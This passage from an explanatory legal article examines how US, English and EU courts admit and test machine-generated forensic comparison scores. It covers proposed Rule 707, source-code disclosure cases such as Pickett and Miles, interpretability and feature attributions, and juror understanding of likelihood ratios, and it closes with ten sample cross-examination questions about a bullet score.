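The draft note to the redraft lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether its output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the result, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. The list is close to what the voice-comparison consensus recommends for laboratories. It has no official force, but a judge could already use it as guidance under Rule 702.

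"Exceptional circumstances" would seldom help a laboratory with a comparison score. The committee had in mind convincing validation tests and objective studies, but someone still has to judge whether the test pairs resemble the case, and a study done without knowledge of that case cannot settle this. The redraft also leaves room for the expert to be absent after the hearing. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, read the word "provide" as allowing the expert's explanation to come in an affidavit. The jury might then see the ratio with nobody to question about it, and the draft note suggests only that the judge warn jurors that machine output can be wrong.

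#### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If a court excludes an expert who cannot show that a program is reliable, it makes little sense to admit the same program's output when no expert testifies. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that prosecutors already call police officers who don't know how a tool works to testify that they used it as trained. It wanted an expert in every case, partly because the documents that would otherwise prove reliability often come from the company selling the tool. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said in May that defenders were seeing such evidence, and gave the example of software that infers relationships from the contents of a phone.

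The Department of Justice wrote in a letter that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Its representative told the committee that judges can already insist on an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association wanted to wait and see what problems arose.

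Capra's cases only partly answer this objection. An AirTag reports a location and does not draw the kind of inference an expert would, so Rule 707 probably would not have applied in *Gafford*. The existing rules kept the evidence out in *Gogic*, and the match in *Gatlin* led to an arrest, not a verdict. But the lack of rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and when a defendant pleads guilty after hearing about a match, the court does not rule on whether the match is admissible.

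Other critics feared that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, praised its goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable output. Capra calls this a misconception, because the rule adds a hurdle where there is now almost none. He is right about the law, but the published text described a way to get output admitted without an expert, which might have prompted lawyers who had never considered it to try. The redraft addresses most of this worry by normally requiring an expert.

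Some critics wanted standards written for machines. One witness complained, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), that lawyers would have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. Capra replied that separate standards would subject the same program to one test when an expert relied on it and another when none did. Rule 702's words are easy enough to adapt to a comparison score. "Sufficient facts or data" concerns the training, calibration and test sources, and "reliable application" concerns the condition of the bullets.

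#### The October symposium and after

The committee planned to discuss the redraft with technologists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for October 15, 2026, in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which had opposed the published draft, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* that the purpose was to find out whether the rule was needed and how to write it.

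By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which blamed worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

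The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract posted by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that proposed Rule 707 "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the published wording, but the committee kept working on the redraft. Bellin agrees that the rules leave a gap when the witness is not an expert, and would fill it by extending the hearsay rule to AI. He thinks the existing rules are adequate when an expert testifies, because the expert must show that the tool is reliable. An examiner will normally present a bullet or handwriting score in court, so Rule 702 or *Frye* will govern for most forensic laboratories whether or not Rule 707 is adopted.

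### England and the European Union

English judges have no equivalent of Rule 702, but they may admit expert opinion only if it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Since 2014 the Criminal Practice Directions have listed factors for judging reliability, including the quality of the data, whether the opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty, and whether other experts have reviewed the method. Judges applying these factors to a trained score would ask much the same questions as they would under Rule 702.

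*R v T* (2010) is the case most likely to be an obstacle to admission. A footwear examiner had calculated a likelihood ratio for a shoe mark from rough figures on how common the sole pattern, size and wear were, and had not shown the calculation in the report. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and disapproved of using such formulas outside DNA and other fields with a firm statistical base. Many statisticians criticised the judgment for treating poor data as a flaw in the reasoning. A laboratory with a validated score could argue that it now has the statistical base the court found missing, but it would have to prove this for its own kind of evidence.

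In *R v Slade* (2015), the same court refused to admit automatic speaker recognition results as fresh evidence in an appeal. The Forensic Science Regulator's code has had statutory force since October 2023, and a court may take into account a laboratory's failure to follow it. Software output is otherwise easy to admit in England, because courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption does not establish that a classifier's ratios are calibrated, since a badly trained model can run without fault. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in early 2025.

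The European Union has no common rule on admissibility. Judges in many member states may weigh any lawfully obtained evidence freely, so disputes are usually about how much weight a score deserves. The Dutch Supreme Court set a useful standard in a 1998 case about a shoemaker who had compared footwear. If the defence challenges an expert's method, the court must examine what the method is, why the expert considers it reliable and whether the expert can apply it competently.

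The EU's AI Act treats as high-risk any AI that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and requires suppliers to document such systems, control the quality of their training data and provide for human oversight. It is debatable whether a score for two bullets evaluates the reliability of evidence or simply produces evidence. The Act does not make compliance a condition of admissibility, but the required documentation could give a defence expert much of the information about training data that published studies often leave out.

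## Cross-examining a score nobody can explain

Once a judge has admitted a score, the defence's main way to challenge it before the jury is to cross-examine the expert who presents it. Cross-examination can fail for three reasons. A company may keep the program's code or data secret. The model may be too complex for anyone to follow, even after full disclosure. Or the expert may not understand a system that other people do. Lawyers call all of these a "black box", but these problems block different questions and need different remedies.

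| Why nobody can explain the score | A question that goes unanswered | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The code or data are secret | Did the training data include guns of this model? | Disclosure, and testing by people independent of the maker |
| The model is too complex | Which marks on these two bullets produced the score? | A simpler model, or tools that estimate what the score depended on |
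| The witness does not understand the system | Why did you use these settings, and what would others have given? | A competent expert |

Patten and colleagues' best cartridge-case network has about 80,000 adjustable parameters, and a lawyer who received all of them would still not know which marks mattered. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* likewise treats the decisions of deep neural networks as a problem that greater transparency does not solve. A formula with seven weights is easy to follow, but only if the vendor discloses them.

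### An expert who did not understand the tool

In *State of New Jersey v. David Ghigliotty* (2020), a murder case, the defence faced a secretive manufacturer and a witness who did not understand its product. One examiner had compared a damaged bullet fragment with the defendant's handgun and excluded the gun. Years later Lieutenant Michael Sandford re-examined the fragment many times without reaching a conclusion. He then took the bullets to Montreal, where an employee of the manufacturer scanned them with BulletTrax, a machine that builds three-dimensional images of a bullet's surface. Back in the laboratory, Sandford used screenshots of the images to choose where to look under the microscope, and identified the gun as the fragment's source.

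Sandford admitted not "fully" understanding the BulletTrax algorithm. The employee, who worked in sales and marketing, knew of no validation studies, and the company refused to provide its manuals. BulletTrax did not give Sandford a score, but an examiner who uses a trained score could end up in the same position.

The New Jersey Appellate Division agreed with the trial judge that prosecutors had to prove that the machine was reliable at a *Frye* hearing before Sandford could testify. Sandford claimed to have relied only on the microscope, but the judges did not accept this because the images had guided the examination. An examiner who runs a score first and then decides by eye could face the same finding.

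However, the defence did not get the algorithms. The appeal judges cancelled the order to produce them because the defence lawyer had requested them without an expert's statement explaining why they were needed.

### Disclosure of code and data

Ten months later, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the defence did have such a statement. Prosecutors had used the DNA program TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. The defence asked for the program's source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that sells it. The trial judge refused, but the appeal court reversed that decision.

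The court held that a defendant can get the source code of novel DNA software, along with records such as bug reports, by showing a "particularized need" for them. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case. A protective order can stop the defence from sharing the code.

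Earlier code reviews influenced the decision. Reviewers had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser used in New Jersey. A review of the New York medical examiner's DNA program led the office to abandon it after thousands of prosecutions. Two computer scientists told the court that this program contained an undisclosed function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. They also described thirteen coding faults in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix's developers (2021) replied that some of the briefs' claims about their software were wrong.

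Other courts have refused such requests. Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency* reprints a California decision that overturned an order to disclose the same TrueAllele code. The New York Court of Appeals also upheld a refusal to disclose the code in *People v Wakefield* (2022), partly because the validation studies had already shown general acceptance. Perlin had testified that the reliability of the software matters, "not the text of the code". According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled*, a court accepted that argument in 2012 and later courts repeated it without much scrutiny, a result the *Pickett* judges called a "house of cards".

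A validation study shows how often a program is wrong on samples like those in the study, while a code review shows whether the program carries out its published method, including on samples nobody has tested. New York courts may still allow such a review in another case, since the concurring opinion in *Wakefield* treated access under a protective order as an open question (New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

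#### Face recognition

The New Jersey cases on face recognition involve something closer to a trained comparison score. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police investigating a shop robbery sent camera images to a state police centre for a face-recognition search, which found no match. The detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department's Real Time Crime Center, which identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division reversed an order denying Arteaga information about the technology. He had asked for thirteen items, including the source code, the error rates, every edited copy of the image and the full list of candidates.

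Other defendants then asked for the same thirteen items. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Tybear Miles* that the list does not apply automatically. Police investigating a murder had searched with a photograph from an Instagram profile. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and in another his images filled the first five places. The state police had no record of either search.

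The judges ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police had used and how, and called this the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Miles can have the source code only by showing a particular need for it, and the defence lawyer had told the court that the code might not help. Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not mention it at trial. The judges disagreed, because the results might help the defence challenge the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect.

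The order of importance in *Miles* also suits trained scores. Anyone can download random-forest software, and the same code gives different scores after training on different bullets. A defence lawyer facing a bullet score could adapt Arteaga's list and ask for:

- the software's name and version, and the date of its last training
- a list of the guns that supplied the training, calibration and test bullets
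- the original scans, with a record of every area the operator left out
- the error rates, and whether they come from test or casework conditions
- every comparison the laboratory ran in the case, including those with other guns
- the operator's name and training

Disclosure helps only defendants who can afford an expert to interpret what is disclosed. Butler (2025), in *Fingerprints of Injustice*, doubts that lawyers would understand released code and proposes a federal agency that would send trained advisers to judges. The defence lawyers' association NACDL adds in *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that public defenders may not be able to hire an expert for every case.

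### Confrontation and hearsay

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, including by cross-examination. The right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution. Wakefield's lawyers argued that the real witness was TrueAllele's source code, and that Perlin was only a stand-in for it.

The New York judges agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, because the company had prepared it for the prosecution. But they held that the source code was not a witness, since it "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". That reason partly restates the defendant's complaint. Their better reason was that people had made choices at each step, and that both the laboratory's analyst and Perlin, who fully understood the software, had testified.

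An examiner who runs a vendor's bullet classifier knows much less about it than Perlin knew about TrueAllele, so this reason is weaker in a bullet case. According to New York Appellate Digest (2019), the lower appeal court also did not rule out that an artificial intelligence system could count as the maker of a statement in another case.

The people who work with the program are easier to cross-examine than the program. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court restricted experts from passing on an absent analyst's statements to support their own opinions. A defence lawyer can therefore ask who scanned the bullet, and may be able to insist that that person testify.

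#### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, so a police officer usually cannot testify that a colleague said the bullets matched. The federal rules count only statements by a person as hearsay, and according to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT gave the same answer.

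Bellin proposed in 2026 to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence, according to the abstract posted by Legal Theory Blog. A judge would then exclude them unless an exception applied. The advantage is that the side offering the output would have to justify it, even without an expert.

One objection is that the hearsay exceptions do not fit a classifier's score. According to the Haub Advocacy Blog, most of them assume a human speaker. Courts admit an "excited utterance", for example, because a startled person has little time to invent a story, and that reason does not apply to software. The federal rules also include a catch-all exception for trustworthy statements. To apply it to a score, a judge would have to look at the training data and the tests, which the rules on experts already require.

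A second objection, older than the proposal, comes from Roth's *Machine Testimony*, which calls the attempts to fit machines into existing categories, including hearsay, "intellectually incoherent". Cross-examination is good at exposing lies, bad memory and poor eyesight, but a classifier's mistakes come from such things as unsuitable training data, and questioning a witness in court is a poor way to find them. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* therefore argues that the rules give litigants too few ways to examine information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to the law professors Cheng and Nunn, supports their idea of a "process-based hearsay rule" that would let opponents examine a standardised process directly.

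Bellin's proposal would also change little for most forensic scores. It leaves expert testimony under the existing rules, and Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible information if experts in the field reasonably do so. The proposal would matter more when an officer reads out a face-recognition result.

### Explanation or testing

Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, argue that models people can understand may perform as well as opaque ones or better, and that opaque models perform predictably worse in settings like criminal justice. Because a defendant's rights are at stake, they want the government to bear a substantial burden of justifying any opaque model it uses in a criminal case.

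The firearms research supports using simpler scores. On Ruger bullets, the random forest was barely better than the correlation between two signatures, a single number that a juror can check by looking at two overlaid lines. For cartridge cases, cell-counting beat the neural network when false matches had to be very rare.

The iPhone study is less favourable to readable models. A single decision tree, the easiest of its models to read, gave ratios that were worse than no evidence at all, while the much more complex CatBoost did far better. Garrett and Rudin could still be right, since they claim only that a readable model can be as accurate. But the result suggests that the government should have to show that the developers tried a serious readable alternative, and how much accuracy it lost.

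Others put testing first. The voice-comparison consensus calls for validation under the conditions of the case and does not require the system to be interpretable. The jury needs to know whether a likelihood ratio of 10,000 is the right size, and on this view only tests on pairs known to come from the same source or different sources can show that.

#### What a readable model lets a lawyer ask

Suppose the bullet forest finds eleven matching striae on a pair of lands. Same-source pairs in Hare and colleagues' data averaged 15.5 and different-source pairs 4.3, so the lawyer can ask why the examiner treats eleven as strong. The lawyer can ask the examiner to point out the eleven striae on the scan and say whether any might be a scratch from the wall the bullet hit. A defence expert can remove any damaged stretch, recalculate the seven features and report the new score.

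A lawyer cannot ask most of these questions about an embedding, because no single number in it represents a mark. The lawyer can ask only about the overall result, such as how well the network performed on damaged bullets. A defence expert could still cover the damaged area and rerun the network, but would need a copy of it.

The forest is only partly readable. An examiner can check its seven inputs but cannot easily explain how 300 trees combined them into 0.87 instead of 0.60. Someone who wanted a fully readable model could use the correlation alone.

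#### Why a readable model can still be wrong

Suppose an examiner uses a rule that starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and doubles it for every consecutive matching stria. A run of thirteen gives 8,192, and any juror could check the arithmetic. Now suppose tests find runs of exactly thirteen in 4% of same-gun pairs and 0.02% of different-gun pairs. The correct ratio is 200, so the rule overstates the evidence by a factor of about 40. A juror could not detect this error by reading the rule, because it comes from wrongly assuming that each further stria is independent evidence.

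Testing has limits too, because it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A readable model helps a lawyer see which conditions are missing. If the score depends on counting striae, for example, the lawyer can ask whether the model was tested on bullets with scratches that the barrel did not make. But only testing can show whether a likelihood ratio is the right size, so a court that had to choose would do better with a well-tested opaque model than with a readable one that nobody had tested on similar bullets.

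### Tools that explain a score

A laboratory can keep a complex model and add a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a score. These estimates are called feature attributions, and one common kind uses Shapley values, which come from game theory.

In an invented example, a forest uses only two features, correlation and matching striae. Its average score over all the training pairs is 0.02. If the analyst fixes the correlation at its value in the case and averages over the striae, the score is 0.60. If the analyst fixes only the striae, it is 0.50. With both fixed, it is 0.87.

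| Order of adding the features | Correlation adds | Matching striae add |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation first | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Matching striae first | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.375 |

The two averages add up to 0.85, the difference between 0.87 and the starting point of 0.02. An examiner could tell the jury that correlation contributed somewhat more than the striae.

These figures depend on the average score used as the starting point. If the analyst calculated it from equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, it might be 0.45, and the contributions would add up to only 0.42 for the same two bullets and the same forest. The calculation can also include impossible pairs, such as two signatures that agree closely but share no striae, and the forest's votes on those pairs mean little.

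For images, the tool usually produces a heat map of the areas that influenced the score. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned settings with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heat map. A heat map that highlights the right part of a cartridge case is therefore weak evidence that the network compares the marks there sensibly.

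The most important limit of an attribution is that it explains only the score, while the likelihood ratio also depends on the scores the laboratory compared that score with. If those came from the wrong guns, even a perfect explanation of the score would not reveal the error.

### What jurors make of the number

Defence lawyers worry that jurors will treat a computer's result as fact, but people may also give expert evidence too little weight. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which about 900 people received a summary of a theft trial with a likelihood ratio in words or numbers. The participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' theorem requires. When the evidence weakly supported guilt, many became less inclined to think the defendant guilty, especially if the expert had used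 words.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested how 541 people judged DNA and shoe-print evidence. Their verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence however the expert expressed it. Their verdicts reflected the strength of the shoe-print evidence only when the expert said how often a random shoe would match, not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio. Many participants also misinterpreted the number. Jurors would probably treat a bullet score more like the shoe print, because they do not already expect it to be very strong evidence.

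The 2023 study that explained the bullet forest in language meant for jurors also measured reactions to testimony about it. Participants rated reliability and credibility highly whichever version they read, so the researchers could learn little about the algorithm's effect. Participants in all three studies worked from written material, whereas real jurors hear cross-examination and deliberate together.

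Judges make the same mistakes. The *Wakefield* opinion says that it was 5.88 billion times more probable that the defendant contributed to the DNA on the cord than that an unrelated person did, but the ratio compares how probable the DNA results are under each hypothesis. The *Pickett* judges were also wrong to write that the ratio compares "the probability of his guilt against a presumption of innocence". Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, argues that critics who say likelihood ratios infringe the presumption of innocence misunderstand what experts do. That defence holds when the listener understands the ratio correctly, so a cross-examiner should begin with what the ratio means.

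### Ten questions about a ratio of 10,000

Suppose an examiner testifies that a random forest gave a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for a damaged bullet and the defendant's pistol. To convert the forest's score into that ratio, the laboratory used bullets from 300 other pistols, with one pair from each for the same-gun scores and one bullet from each for the different-gun scores. It then tested the system on 200 more pistols. All the figures are invented.

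| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it 10,000 to 1 that this pistol fired the bullet? | No. A score like this is 10,000 times more probable if it did. The odds also depend on the other evidence. | In effect, yes. |
| 2. Is that a ratio for the marks or for the score? | For the score, which measures how alike the bullets are and not how common such marks are. | It's the same thing. |
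| 3. Which guns did you use for comparison? | 300 pistols of this make and model. We chose them before we scanned the questioned bullet. | The standard database. |
| 4. Did the forest train on any of them? | No. We used different guns for training, conversion and testing. | Its error rate is under 1%. |
| 5. How many test bullets were as damaged as this one? | Sixty, and here are the results for those alone. | The program has passed validation. |
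| 6. How many different-gun pairs scored this high? | None of 44,850, but many of those pairs share a gun, so they are worth far fewer independent ones. | None, so a false match is practically impossible. |
| 7. In your test, how many different-gun pairs got a ratio of 1,000 or more? | Seven of 19,900. A calibrated system should give no more than about 20. | The system is 99.9% accurate. |
| 8. Which marks produced this score? | These, on the aligned scans. We left out one land because it was torn. | The algorithm considers everything together. |
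| 9. Would another scan have given another number? | Yes. Ten repeat scans gave ratios from 4,000 to 15,000. | No, a computer always gives the same answer. |
| 10. Can our expert repeat the calculation? | Yes. We sent the scans, the software version and all the comparison scores in March. | The company doesn't allow it. |

An example would help counsel follow up on the first answer. If, before the comparison, 100,000 other pistols were each as likely as the defendant's to have fired the bullet, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves a probability of only about 9% that the defendant's pistol fired it.

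The lawyer can also ask whether the likelihood ratio is specific to this pistol. An expert who says yes should have compared the known bullet with bullets from other guns. One bullet from each of 300 pistols gives only 300 such comparisons. If none of them scored as high as the pair in the case, and half of the same-gun pairs did, the data support a ratio of about 150 at most.

The sixth question is the most damaging. Half of the same-gun pairs score this high, so 44,850 independent different-gun pairs would support a ratio of up to about 22,000. But 300 guns make only 150 different-gun pairs if no gun appears twice. With 150 pairs, the true rate of such scores among different-gun pairs could be as high as 2%, which supports a ratio of only about 25. The real strength of the data is somewhere in between, and the expert probably cannot say where. The lawyer can then ask why the report gives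 10,000 without a range.

If the laboratory had used an embedding, the expert would have no good answer to the eighth question, and the fifth and seventh would matter more. A heat map is a good answer only if the expert can show that it changes when the marks do.

A defence lawyer should know most of these answers before the trial, because good answers strengthen the prosecution's case. The tenth question in particular belongs in a pretrial disclosure request, with a statement from a defence expert, as the *Ghigliotty* and *Pickett* rulings require in New Jersey. If the lawyer first learns in front of the jury that the company will not release the data, it is usually too late to test the score.
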